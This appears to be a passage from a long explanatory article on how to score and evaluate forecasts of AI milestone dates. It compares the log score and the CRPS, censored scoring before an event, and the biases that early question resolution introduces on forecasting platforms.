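Both scores apply to a forecast at a single moment. Metaculus averages them over the life of a question, with special treatment for questions that resolve early.

### Should a near miss count?

Early, Late and Narrow illustrate the disagreement over whether to use the log score or the CRPS. If the event happens at year four, Narrow scores well under one rule and poorly under the other.

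| | Early | Late | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −2.39 | −2.95 | −5.27 |
| CRPS in years (lower is better) | 0.94 | 4.23 | 0.83 |

Narrow ranks first under the CRPS because nearly all of Narrow's probability was within 18 months of the actual date. Someone who planned for the milestone to arrive in three years would have been ready about a year too soon. Narrow ranks last under the log score because Narrow gave almost no probability to a wait of four years, so someone who sold insurance against a delay at Narrow's odds would have gone bankrupt.

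This disagreement doesn't go away with more data. Du considers outcomes that follow a standard normal distribution and two forecasters who have the right centre but the wrong spread, one twice as wide as it should be and the other half as wide. The wide forecast has the better (higher) expected log score, −1.74 against −2.23, while the narrow one has the better (lower) expected CRPS, 0.61 against 0.66. Both rules would rank the correct forecast first, but they can still disagree about which of two incorrect forecasts is better.

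The choice of scoring rule also affected how forecasts compared on real AI questions. Metaculus analysed 88 resolved questions with numerical or date answers, using a CRPS rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where lower scores are better. The Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts, scored 0.096. The Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to successful forecasters and pushed the result towards extremes, scored 0.103. A flat forecast would have scored 0.172. The two aggregates were roughly level on the CRPS, but the Community Prediction did better on the log score. One of the analysts explained in the comments that both had been overconfident on the worst questions, and that pushing forecasts towards extremes had made the overconfidence worse. The log score penalised those errors much more heavily than the CRPS did.

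Defenders of the log score think this sensitivity is an advantage. Metaculus says it uses log scores because they respond more to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and it aims to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. An AI milestone that arrives far earlier than almost anyone expected would be such an event. A forecaster who gave it a 5% chance was much more useful than one who gave it 0.1%, but their Brier scores on a by-date question would be close, at 0.90 and 1.00.

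They also argue that a forecaster's score should depend only on how likely the forecaster considered what actually happened. Statisticians call such a rule local. For continuous quantities such as dates, every smooth rule that is both proper and local is a rescaled log score. Du objects that a non-local rule can favour a forecaster who ruled out the actual outcome over one who considered it likely. This can happen when forecasts have two peaks, as they naturally would for someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or stall.

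Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance to arrival between years one and three and 50% to arrival between years eleven and thirteen. A second gives 50% to years six to eight and 50% to years sixteen to eighteen. The milestone arrives at year seven. The first forecaster gave that date no probability and the second gave half the probability to the two years around it, yet the first has the better CRPS, 2.33 compared with 2.58. This is because the second forecaster's other range was centered ten years too late, while both of the first forecaster's ranges were centered five years away.

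Defenders of the CRPS would say that forecasters should be penalised for being ten years out. *Forecasting rules and their flaws* illustrates their case with two forecasts of the number of goals in a football match. Both gave the actual result the same probability, so they get the same log score, but one gets a worse CRPS because it also gave significant probability to results that were far off. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) makes a similar argument about grading medical images, where confusing neighbouring grades of a disease is less serious than confusing distant ones. Dates are also ordered, and a company that expects a milestone in 2030 usually loses more if it arrives in 2040 than in 2031.

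The log score can also depend too much on details the forecaster hardly considered. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports the long-standing criticism that the log score is sensitive to small changes in the distribution. If Narrow had mixed in a 10% weight on Early's distribution, Narrow's log score would have improved from −5.27 to −4.28, but few people can say whether their tails should be that thick. In the comments on Metaculus's analysis, the analyst thought local rules such as the log score had more attractive theoretical properties but probably added noise in practice.

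When Metaculus surveyed its users, many found it counterintuitive that the log score gave no credit for being close. Many disliked how non-local rules handled forecasts with two peaks. The results were fairly evenly split, and the site kept the log score.

The log score is better for judging whose beliefs about an AI milestone were better supported, because the difference between two forecasters' scores is the log of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual date, and it doesn't depend on the time scale. The log score needs a minimum probability, since giving the actual date zero probability even once can outweigh everything else in a forecaster's record. The CRPS is better when the harm from an error grows roughly in proportion to the number of years the forecast is off. Anyone can calculate both scores if forecasters publish their full distributions in advance.

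## Scoring a date forecast before the event

The log score and the CRPS both require an event date, and many AI milestones haven't happened yet. Four years after Early and Late made their forecasts, the event time may still be right-censored at the evaluation date, τ, meaning that the evaluator knows only that it is later than τ.

Four years without the milestone are evidence in Late's favour, because Early thought it much more likely to arrive in that time than Late did. But the evaluator can't yet check either forecast beyond year four, so a fair score has to leave that part out.

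### Two scores that stop at the evaluation date

If the milestone arrived at time t, on or before τ, the censored log score is ln f(t), as usual. If it hasn't arrived by τ, the score is ln(1 − F(τ)), the log of the probability that the forecaster gave to a wait longer than τ.

The cut-off CRPS is the ordinary CRPS with a last deadline:

cut-off CRPS(F, t) = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds, over deadlines s from zero to τ.

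If the milestone hasn't arrived by τ, the answer at each of these deadlines is No, and the score is the integral of F(s)². The scores for an evaluation at year four are as follows.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| No milestone yet, censored log score (higher is better) | −0.92 | −0.28 |
| No milestone yet, cut-off CRPS (lower is better) | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Milestone at year two, censored log score | −1.93 | −2.81 |
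| Milestone at year two, cut-off CRPS | 0.62 | 1.34 |

Late does better than Early on both scores if the milestone hasn't arrived after four years, and worse on both if it arrived at year two. In the first case the log scores differ by 0.65 because Late gave about 1.9 times as much probability as Early to a wait of more than four years.

Both scores are proper for the part of the forecast before τ. By year four, every by-date question with a deadline up to year four has resolved, whether or not the milestone has arrived. The cut-off CRPS adds up the Brier scores for those questions, so it is proper for the same reason as the full CRPS. For the log score, "later than year four" is one more possible outcome alongside the earlier dates. Taggart and colleagues prove more generally that an evaluator can merge all dates after τ into one outcome, in both the forecast and the record, and then apply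 any strictly proper score.

Their result is a special case of a theorem in *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023). The paper also examines scores based on conditional distributions, which an evaluator interested only in the next four years might produce by rescaling each forecast so that its probabilities for those years add up to 100%. These scores aren't strictly proper for the period, because rescaling discards the total probability of arrival within it. If one forecaster gave a 1% chance to arrival within four years and another gave 99%, but both spread it over the four years in the same proportions, the rescaled forecasts would be identical.

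Neither the censored log score nor the cut-off CRPS depends on how a forecaster spread probability after τ. Someone could agree with Late about every deadline up to year four but believe the milestone would never arrive after that. At year four, the two would have the same score whatever had happened.

A positive probability of "never" therefore causes no difficulty. If Late gave "never" a 20% chance, the ordinary CRPS would be infinite, but with no milestone by year four the cut-off CRPS would be 0.05. A complete sceptic, who gave the milestone no chance of ever arriving, would get a perfect score of zero on both the log score and the cut-off CRPS, as would someone who was certain it would arrive at year six. But if the milestone had arrived at year two, the sceptic's log score would have been minus infinity and the cut-off CRPS would have been 2, worse than Late's.

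If the milestone hasn't arrived by τ, the score at τ is only the first part of the final score. Late leads at year four, but if the milestone then arrives at year 4.5, the deadlines after year four add 0.47 to Early's CRPS and 3.90 to Late's. The totals are 1.07 and 3.98, so Late finishes far behind. Early would finish ahead on the CRPS if the milestone arrived before about year eight, and on the log score if it arrived before about year seven and a half. Given no milestone by year four, Early's distribution gives a 61% chance of arrival before year eight or so, while Late's gives 25%.

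### Why the evaluator can't skip the unresolved cases

Even when an evaluator has many forecasts, setting aside the unresolved cases and scoring the rest normally gives misleading results, as the simulated assembly line of Taggart and colleagues shows. Each product's lifetime was the sum of three random parts, averaging three months, two months and one month. The table gives the five forecasters' average CRPS under three methods, and lower scores are better.

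| Forecaster | Information and assumptions | Only products that failed by month 4 | All products, cut off at month 6 | All products, cut off at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | Knew only the overall spread of lifetimes | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Muli | Knew the first part | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Hannah | Knew the first two parts | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Penny | Knew the first two parts, but assumed that the last averaged half a month | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
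| Omar | Knew the first two parts, but assumed that the last averaged three months | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

Hannah had the most information and used it correctly, so a sound method should rank her first. About 21% of the products had failed by month four. When Taggart and colleagues scored only those products, Penny beat Hannah, although Penny's forecasts were systematically too early.

Penny won because the sample included only products that had already failed. If the first two parts of a product's lifetime add up to 3.5 months, it can fail by month four only if the last part is shorter than half a month. The failed products therefore tended to have short last parts, which Penny wrongly assumed was true of all products. The cut-off CRPS keeps every product in the sample, and with cut-offs at six and twelve months it ranked Hannah first, as did the censored log score.

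A forecaster who knew that the evaluator would skip unresolved cases could exploit this by reporting probabilities conditional on the event happening before the evaluation. Late believes there is a 13% chance of arrival within two years and a 24% chance within four, but would do best to report 53% and 100%.

A review of AI forecasts could easily make the mistake of scoring only the milestones that have arrived. Suppose that in 2030 someone reviews a list of 100 milestones from 2026, finds that 30 have arrived, and checks who came closest on those 30. Forecasters who expected everything to happen quickly would do better than they deserved, because the review would leave out the 70 milestones on which they had been most wrong. The same selection error can affect real track records when questions resolve early.

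The choice of τ also matters when nobody's forecasts are ideal. Omar beat Muli with a cut-off at month six but lost to him with a cut-off at month twelve. Omar knew more than Muli, which helped him at deadlines up to about six and a half months, but he tended to predict dates that were too late, which hurt his score more at longer deadlines. Taggart and colleagues interpret the cut-off CRPS as a measure of accuracy for people whose decisions depend on deadlines between now and τ. A government deciding what to do about AI within four years could reasonably use a ranking made at year four. Someone planning a power station that will take ten years to build would need to be more careful with that ranking.

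With enough cases, an evaluator can learn something even when most are unresolved. In the comparison of two river forecasting systems, the river stayed below the minor flood level throughout the seven-day forecast at more than 81% of the 665 issue times. One system still had a significantly better cut-off CRPS, 3.29 hours compared with 3.74.

### Why the survival-CRPS fails

An earlier adaptation of the CRPS, the survival-CRPS, covers all deadlines if the event has happened by τ, but only deadlines up to τ if it hasn't. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this score isn't proper, contrary to its inventors' claim.

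The problem is the deadlines after τ, which affect the score only if the event has already happened. In that case they all resolve Yes, so giving them less than 100% can only worsen the forecaster's score. The same is true of a question about whether AGI will ever happen.

Suppose a forecaster shares Late's beliefs and knows she will be scored with the survival-CRPS at year four. If she reports honestly, her expected score is 1.43. If she instead reports Late's probabilities for every deadline before year four and then jumps to 100% at year four, her expected score improves to 0.42, even though she believes the milestone has a 24% chance of arriving by then.

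In an example by Rindt and colleagues, a false distribution scored 1.65 on the survival-CRPS and the true one scored 3.88, even though lower is supposed to be better. The same kind of error occurred in the simulated assembly line, where the survival-CRPS at two months ranked Penny ahead of Hannah.

Rindt and colleagues found a similar problem with time-dependent concordance, which measures how well a forecaster ranked cases by how soon their events would happen. They constructed a false forecast that scored 0.749, while the true one scored 0.541 (higher is better). Grading AI forecasters on whether they put milestones in the right order could therefore favour the wrong forecaster. By contrast, they proved that the censored log score is proper if the evaluation date is independent of the event date.

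### Medians, ranges and means

Many forecasters of AI milestones publish only a median or a range. An evaluator can score these before the event by replacing any date later than τ with τ, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then applying the ordinary quantile or interval score.

If the milestone has not arrived by year four, the outcome counts as four. Early's median was three, so its quantile score is half of the one-year gap, or 0.5. Late's median of ten also becomes four, so Late receives no penalty. Early's 80% interval shrinks to 0.46–4 years and scores 0.35, while Late's shrinks to 1.52–4 years and scores 0.25. Late's lower score is slightly better because its interval excluded more of the early period, when the milestone did not arrive.

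Both forecasters' 90% dates were later than year four, so both score zero and the evaluator learns nothing from them. Taggart and colleagues had the same problem with Lucy and Muli. At a cut-off of six months, both forecasters' 90% dates had moved back to month six for about 97% of the products. Even 10,000 products weren't enough to show that Muli was better, and the researchers needed 500,000. Late percentiles are among the most interesting parts of an AI forecast, but they take the longest to test.

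The method works for medians because cutting off a distribution at τ and then finding its median gives the same date as finding the median first and then moving it back to τ if it is later. This isn't true of means, and Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can correct for this.

Their proof uses two forecasts that differ only after τ. Suppose τ is four years. One forecast spreads its probability evenly over the next six years, so its mean is three years. The other is identical up to year four but puts the remaining third of its probability closer to year four, with a density that falls steadily to zero at year six. Its mean is about 2.89 years. The two means differ even though both are earlier than year four.

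But each possible record at year four has the same probability under both forecasts, so the report with the best expected score under one also has the best expected score under the other. The rule therefore can't make 3 the best report for people who believe the first forecast and 2.89 the best report for people who believe the second.

A forecaster who averages arrival dates over many simulations of AI progress has another problem, because a simulation that ends before the milestone arrives has no date to average. Asking for the median or several percentiles instead avoids both problems.

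### When the evaluation date is random

Evaluators don't always fix τ in advance. They might score forecasts when a grant runs out or a website closes. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the cut-off scores to random evaluation dates.

If the evaluator knows the evaluation date in every case, the formulas stay the same, with that date as τ. Scoring is harder when the milestone arrives first and nobody ever finds out when the evaluation would have taken place. The log score is still ln f(t), because it doesn't depend on what would have happened later, but the CRPS depends on the evaluation date, which determines how many deadlines after the event should count.

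Jonkers and colleagues solve this by averaging over the possible evaluation dates. If the milestone arrived at t, the score is

∫ F(s)² ds, from 0 to t, plus ∫ w(s)(1 − F(s))² ds, from t upwards.

The weight w(s) is the chance that the evaluation date would have been later than s, given that it was later than t. Suppose a funder was equally likely to end a forecasting project at year four or at year ten, and the milestone arrived at year two. Deadlines between years two and four then have a weight of 1, those between years four and ten have a weight of 0.5, and later ones have a weight of 0. With these weights, Early scores 0.78 and Late scores 2.51.

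The weights must come from the process that sets the evaluation date and be the same for every forecaster. Some earlier scores calculated their weights from the forecast, which let forecasters influence how they were scored. To test this weakness, Jonkers and colleagues built several forecasts that put nearly all their probability at the far end of the time range. On one of the older scores, where lower is better, the best of these got 4.60 and beat the true distribution, which got 6.25. On the new CRPS, the true distribution won, with 1.02 against 1.70.

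The new scores also ranked the true distribution first in three other simulations, in which observation ended at a fixed time, at random, or at a time that depended on known characteristics of each case. The researchers then replaced the true distribution of evaluation dates with estimates, some based on a wrong model. The ranking usually stayed the same, though in one case a slightly wrong forecast scored just better than the true one.

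No weighting can extend the test past the last possible evaluation date. Jonkers and colleagues give the example of a study that follows people for two years. Its data can't test a five-year probability without an assumption about the other three years.

### Assessments prompted by a breakthrough

All of these methods assume that the evaluation date is independent of the event date, given what the forecasters knew. A date fixed in advance meets this condition automatically, but a random date may not, even if it is recorded accurately.

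Jonkers and colleagues discuss the problem for patients in intensive care. Doctors can check a forecast of kidney injury only until the patient leaves the unit or dies. Unmeasured severity of illness may affect both the chance of injury and when the patient leaves. The true distribution might then not get the best score, and one generally can't tell from the data alone how large the distortion is.

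An AI breakthrough can have the same effect as a patient's hidden illness, since it may bring forward both the milestone and the assessment. Suppose impressive results always appear six months before a milestone, and commentators respond each time by scoring the old forecasts. The milestone will never have arrived when they do this, so Late would beat Early every time, even if Early's distribution were exactly right.

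The cut-off CRPS can also go wrong when the milestone's arrival prompts the assessment. Suppose the milestone arrives at year four and an evaluator scores the forecasts about five weeks later, at year 4.1.

| | Early | Late | Complete sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off CRPS (lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Censored log score (higher is better) | −2.39 | −2.95 | minus infinity |

The sceptic, who thought the milestone was impossible, has the best CRPS five weeks after it happened. Early was penalised at every deadline before year four for expecting the milestone, and the evaluation ended before the later deadlines could count against the other two. If the evaluator had fixed year 4.1 in advance, this would have been an unlucky result from a sound method. But the evaluator chose the date because the milestone had just happened, so the same thing would happen every time.

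The log score ranks the three sensibly in this case. It fails if the evaluator never assesses the milestones that haven't arrived, which is the assembly-line error again. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive. If people judge forecasters only after a dramatic event, forecasters gain by exaggerating its probability, since no one penalizes the exaggeration when the event doesn't happen.

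Some breakthroughs can prompt an assessment without violating the assumption. For example, a surprising result in protein design might prompt a magazine to review old predictions about household robots, but the timing of that review would reveal little about when the robots will arrive. The assumption fails if learning only the date of the assessment would change someone's estimate of when the milestone will arrive. Even then, it can still hold for forecasts made after the breakthrough, because the forecasters could already take the breakthrough into account.

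The simplest protection is to announce the evaluation dates in advance, for example every 1 January, and to publish the scores even if nothing notable has happened. If a breakthrough in September leads people to ask who was right, the evaluator can point to the last January scores and wait until the next January to score the forecasts again.

The evaluator should also choose the milestones without looking at which have arrived. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), it is sound to select cases by their forecasts but not by their outcomes. For example, a review could fairly cover every milestone that a forecaster gave at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, but it would be unfair to cover only the milestones that had arrived by then.

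## How early resolution distorts incentives and track records

A by-date question can resolve Yes as soon as the milestone arrives, but it can resolve No only at its deadline. For example, a question about whether a milestone will arrive by the end of 2030 could resolve Yes next month but can't resolve No until 2031.

Early resolution lets people on some forecasting sites improve their expected scores by reporting higher probabilities than they believe. It also means that, for years after a set of questions opens, the resolved ones include too many early arrivals, so accurate forecasters look as if they expected progress to be slower than it was.

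### Why an average up to resolution rewards overstatement

Forecasting sites let people change their forecasts while a question is open. If only the last forecast counted, everyone would do best to wait until the answer was nearly certain. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) announced that the site would instead score whatever forecast is standing at each moment and average the scores over time. This rewards people for forecasting early and for being right for as long as possible.

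Averaging scores over time is harmless if everyone knows in advance which period the average will cover. But if the average stops when the question resolves, an early Yes shortens the period and gives the first forecasts more weight.

For example, a forecaster might report the probability that a milestone will arrive within a year, once at the start and again after six months. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it arrives in the first half-year and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that it arrives in the second. For simplicity, the milestone can arrive only at the very end of a half-year. The chance of no milestone is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so her honest first report is 36%.

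| What happens | Chance | Weight of the first report if the average stops at resolution | Weight if the average runs to the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives in the first half-year | 20% | 1 | 1/2 |
| Milestone arrives in the second half-year | 16% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No milestone | 64% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the average stops at resolution, the two Yes outcomes have a combined weight of 0.20 × 1 + 0.16 × 1/2 = 0.28, and the No outcome has a weight of 0.64 × 1/2 = 0.32. A first report of p therefore adds 0.28(1 − p)² + 0.32p² to the forecaster's expected Brier score, which is lowest at p = 0.28/0.60, or about 47%. Her expected score for the whole question is 0.220 if she honestly reports 36% and 0.213 if she reports 47%, and lower is better. After six months she has no reason to misreport, because Yes and No would give her second report the same weight.

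The incentive is stronger when a question lasts longer and could resolve at many different times. Early and Late, the invented forecasters with medians of three and ten years, might answer a four-year question on a site that scores them every month. Late believes the chance of Yes is 24% but would do best to report 61% in the first month. Early believes it is 60% and would do best to report 90%. The best report gets closer to the honest one as the deadline approaches, and the two are the same in the last month.

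### Counting the time after resolution

Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the whole period up to the scheduled close. If a question resolves early, everyone scores zero from then until the scheduled close, and those zeros count in the average. Metaculus calls this score truncation. In the half-year example, the first report now has a weight of one half whatever happens. The honest forecaster now expects a better score than the one who reports 47%, at 0.179 compared with 0.185.

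Metaculus explains the fix by treating each day of a question's life as a separate question. Each day's score is proper, so the total is proper too, provided the site sets the days' weights in advance. Stopping the average at resolution breaks this condition because it gives extra weight, after the fact, to the days before an early Yes.

Any score works for the remaining days, not just zero, as long as forecasters can't change it through their reports. But the choice affects what the total means. Zero is a perfect Brier score, whereas on Metaculus's Baseline score it is what a forecast of 50% would get.

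An older version of Metaculus's guide has an example about losing a job. Alex has a performance review this week and thinks there is a 20% chance of failing it and being fired immediately. Otherwise, there is a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecasts are 24% this week and 5% for the other 51 weeks. The guide compares these with reporting 99% this week and 5% afterwards, using the Baseline score, where higher is better.

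| Expected Baseline score | Honest strategy | 99% in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Average stops at resolution | +36 | +68 |
| Average runs to the scheduled close | +56 | +48 |

Alex could do slightly better still under the first rule, since the best report for the first week is about 93%.

One drawback of truncation is that good forecasts get tiny scores when a question resolves early. If a milestone arrives three months into a four-year question, the forecasts count for only a sixteenth of the period. Early's 60% would have a Baseline score of +27 at any one moment, and Late's 24% would have −105. After truncation the scores are about +2 and −7, so an arrival that Late considered very unlikely barely affects Late's record.

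The small numbers are fine for incentives but misleading as a measure of who was right. To measure that, an evaluator could use what Metaculus calls a spot score, which covers only the forecast standing at one specified time, regardless of how long it stood. Early and Late would keep their scores of +27 and −105. A spot score doesn't need truncation because it uses a single report, which has the same weight whether the question resolves Yes or No. The evaluator should choose the time in advance.

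### The flaw in Good Judgment Open's rule

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule isn't proper. The site averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the result by their participation rate, the share of the question's days on which they had an active forecast. If a 100-day question resolved after ten days, someone who had forecast throughout those ten days got credit for 100% participation, not 10%.

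In the main example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves No after a year. A forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks, because those weeks make up the whole score if the answer is Yes but only 2/52 of it if the answer is No.

Sempere and Lawsen call the incentive to misreport "practically unbounded". They say that someone who believes an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance afterwards, should report 99.86%. That figure appears to be a slip, with 1% entered as 1, because their formula gives about 88%. Their conclusion still holds, because the best report approaches 100% as the first period becomes a smaller share of the question's duration.

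It is harder to tell how much this affected real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, on which they think the site's consensus started out too high. They doubt that anyone exaggerated deliberately. People who happen to overstate may rise in the rankings, and others may learn the habit by treating their scores as feedback. But this is only one question, and the crowd could have overestimated the probability for many other reasons.

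The flaw might also have affected research on how to combine forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme that the site grew out of, won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. One of its methods was to push the crowd's combined probability towards 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen show that an improper rule can reward this even when the original probability was correct. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and no chance afterwards, raising the first forecast from 60% to 75% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150. Under a proper Brier score, the same change would worsen the expected score from 0.240 to 0.263.

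They guess that the effect on the tournament's findings was small. The project's best forecasters reportedly beat other research teams by 35% to 72%, which is more than this flaw could plausibly explain. Good Judgment Inc, which runs the site, told them it already knew about the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the tournament, but that the other participants voted not to correct it. The company also said that the private platform for its superforecasters, people selected for their past forecasting accuracy, had a proper rule.

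The public site seems to have kept the old scoring method. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, still describes averaging a person's daily Brier scores over the days when they had an active forecast. The site subtracts the crowd's median score for those days and multiplies the difference by the participation rate. By-date questions generally close as soon as the event happens, and the FAQ doesn't mention counting the remaining days. It defines participation as a percentage of "possible days", which could in principle include days after an early close, but nothing suggests that it does. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't remove the incentive, because one person's report hardly changes the median.

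Sempere and Lawsen propose multiplying a question's score by n% if it resolves n% of the way through. This is equivalent to Metaculus's zeros, but the terms are confusing because Sempere and Lawsen describe the flawed rule as truncating the participation rate, while Metaculus uses "truncation" for the fix.

Neither remedy deals with impatience. A forecaster in the top 1% on another site, CSET-Foretell, commented on a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within about four years. "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points", they wrote, adding that a No resolution would take years and that by then they probably wouldn't care about their predictions on the site.

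Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of Yes, and cares half as much about a score that arrives at the deadline as about one that arrives early. If Yes would resolve the question early and No would resolve it only at the deadline, the report that suits them best is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, even under a proper Brier score. Lehmann (2025) warns in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* that this distortion can't easily be eliminated, because it changes the forecasts themselves. The long deadlines on many AI questions make it worse, since few people can be sure they will still be using a forecasting site in 2040.

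### Checking whether dates are calibrated

The second problem is that early resolution distorts track records even if everyone reports honestly. Showing this requires a way to check the calibration of dates, and there are two common ones.

The simpler check is interval coverage, the share of events that fell inside the forecasters' stated ranges. Over many milestones, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the arrival dates. The other check uses each event's percentile, the value of F on the day the milestone arrived. An arrival at year four falls at Early's 60th percentile and Late's 24th. If forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly, with a tenth of events in each ten-point band. Too many low percentiles mean events came sooner than the forecasts implied. Too many at both ends mean the distributions were too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they were too wide.

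Percentiles can show errors that coverage doesn't. Suppose 80% of events fell between a forecaster's 10th and 20th percentiles and the rest fell below the 10th. The forecaster's 80% intervals, which run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, would contain the right share of events, even though the forecaster expected the events to happen much later than they did.

Both checks require all the events to have happened. The table covers 100 hypothetical, independent milestones for which Late's distribution, with its ten-year median, is exactly right. It shows what an evaluator would find, on average, by looking only at the milestones that had arrived.

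| Years since the forecasts | Milestones that have arrived | Arrivals before the forecast median | Arrivals inside the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 100% | 23% |
| 5 | 29 | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 50 | 100% | 80% |
| 20 | 75 | 67% | 87% |
| 40 | 94 | 53% | 85% |

About 13 of the 100 milestones arrive within two years, since 1 − 2^(−2/10) is 0.129. All of them fall below the 13th percentile of the forecasts, so they all look surprisingly early. The forecasters' median was ten years, but half of these milestones took less than one. Only about three of the 13 fall inside the 80% interval, which starts at a year and a half. An evaluator who saw only these 13 would conclude that the forecasters had badly underestimated the pace of progress, even though their probabilities were correct.

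The distortion is still present after ten years, when half the milestones have arrived, all of them before the forecast median. Interval coverage at that point happens to be exactly 80%, so the forecasts pass the coverage test while appearing to fail the median test.

An evaluator can correct this by keeping the pending milestones in the count. After two years, about 13 of the 100 milestones should have arrived, ten of them before their 10th percentile, and on average this is what happens. If the forecasts differ between milestones, the evaluator can add up each milestone's forecast probability of arriving by now and compare the sum with the number that arrived. Like the censored scores, this comparison doesn't test forecasts about later dates.

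### The same bias in by-date questions

By-date questions have the same problem if a record includes every question that has resolved. Suppose a site asks 1,000 questions about milestones like Late's, half with a two-year deadline and half with a ten-year deadline. The honest forecasts are 12.9% and 50%. After two years, all 500 two-year questions have resolved, about 65 of them Yes. About 65 of the ten-year questions have also resolved, all Yes, and the other 435 or so are still open.

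The site's record now contains 565 questions. The forecasts averaged 17%, but 23% of the questions resolved Yes. The forecasts of 50% look especially bad because every event in that group happened.

Lehmann calls this surprisingly-early bias and demonstrates it with a simulation of 100,000 independent events. Each event's date followed its own bell curve, and each question had a random deadline. A perfect forecaster knew every curve and reported the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked the forecaster's calibration at ten evenly spaced times, each time using all the questions that had resolved so far. At the first nine checks, those events had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. The forecasts looked calibrated only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

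Real forecasts show the same effect on a smaller scale. Lehmann obtained all the resolved yes-or-no forecasts available from Metaculus in August 2024, a total of 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events, or 1.7%, were scheduled to end after the data was collected. Two of these questions, both already resolved Yes, asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026 and whether the US would list the gray wolf as threatened or endangered again before 2030.

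Including the 35 events raised the frequency of Yes resolutions, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann points out that including them couldn't have lowered the frequency, because an event that resolves before its deadline must have happened. An error of 1.47 points is small for a whole website, but long-range questions made up a tiny share of this sample. The error could be much larger in a record made up mainly of AI milestones with deadlines ten or twenty years away.

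The bias can also hide real errors. In the invented record of 565 questions, the Yes rate is about a third higher than the average forecast, so a forecaster who had overstated every probability by a third would seem to have predicted the right number of milestones. Lehmann worries that people who learn from such a record will become worse forecasters. If someone had already picked up a habit of overstating from an improper scoring rule, the site's history would seem to confirm it.

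### Waiting for the scheduled end

Lehmann's remedy is to keep only the questions whose scheduled end has passed, regardless of when they resolved. A question then enters the record on the same day whether the answer is Yes or No. For the site with 1,000 questions, the record after two years would contain only the 500 short ones, which were forecast at 12.9% and resolved Yes 12.9% of the time. This rule excludes the Kabul question from an analysis done in August 2024 but allows it after 11 September 2026. According to Lehmann, Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for the bias.

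The evaluator has to filter by the original deadline, which may not be easy to find in a site's records. For example, after the event has happened, GJ Open lists an official closing date for the question that depends on when the event happened.

The wait is a more serious drawback. If forecasters were asked in 2020 whether a milestone would arrive by 2040, and it arrived in 2025, the remedy keeps the question out of the record for another 15 years, even though it may seem the most interesting evidence available. Including it in 2025 would mean counting it only because the answer was Yes, while similar questions heading for No were still missing.

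Lehmann illustrates the difficulty with earthquakes. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019 a sequence with magnitudes up to 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. Nobody can properly test the 30-year probabilities until 2038, even though this looks like a failure, because more earthquakes could happen before then.

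An evaluator can avoid waiting by assuming that the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance over 30 years then becomes a chance of just under 4% over the 11 years to 2019, and the evaluator can compare such figures for every area with the earthquakes so far. This assumption is fairly natural for earthquakes but much less so for AI, where many forecasters expect the hazard rate to rise or fall sharply. An evaluator who assumed a constant rate for AI could end up testing that assumption instead of the forecast.

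Asking for the whole distribution at the start is better, as Lehmann also recommends. If the survey had published a probability for each year, anyone could have checked the forecast up to the present. If a forecaster says only that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, evaluators have nothing to check in 2030.

### The record of 41 AI date questions

An older review found 41 date questions about AI on Metaculus, seven of which had resolved. Six of the seven events came earlier than the community expected, and five came before the community's 25th percentile. On their own, those figures suggest that Metaculus users greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress.

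The reviewer suspected that the seven were an unrepresentative sample, so he or she checked how likely the community had thought each of all 41 questions was to resolve by then. The expected numbers in the table are calculated from the lowest and highest probabilities in each band.

| Community's probability that the question would have resolved | Questions | Expected to resolve | Actually resolved |
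|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

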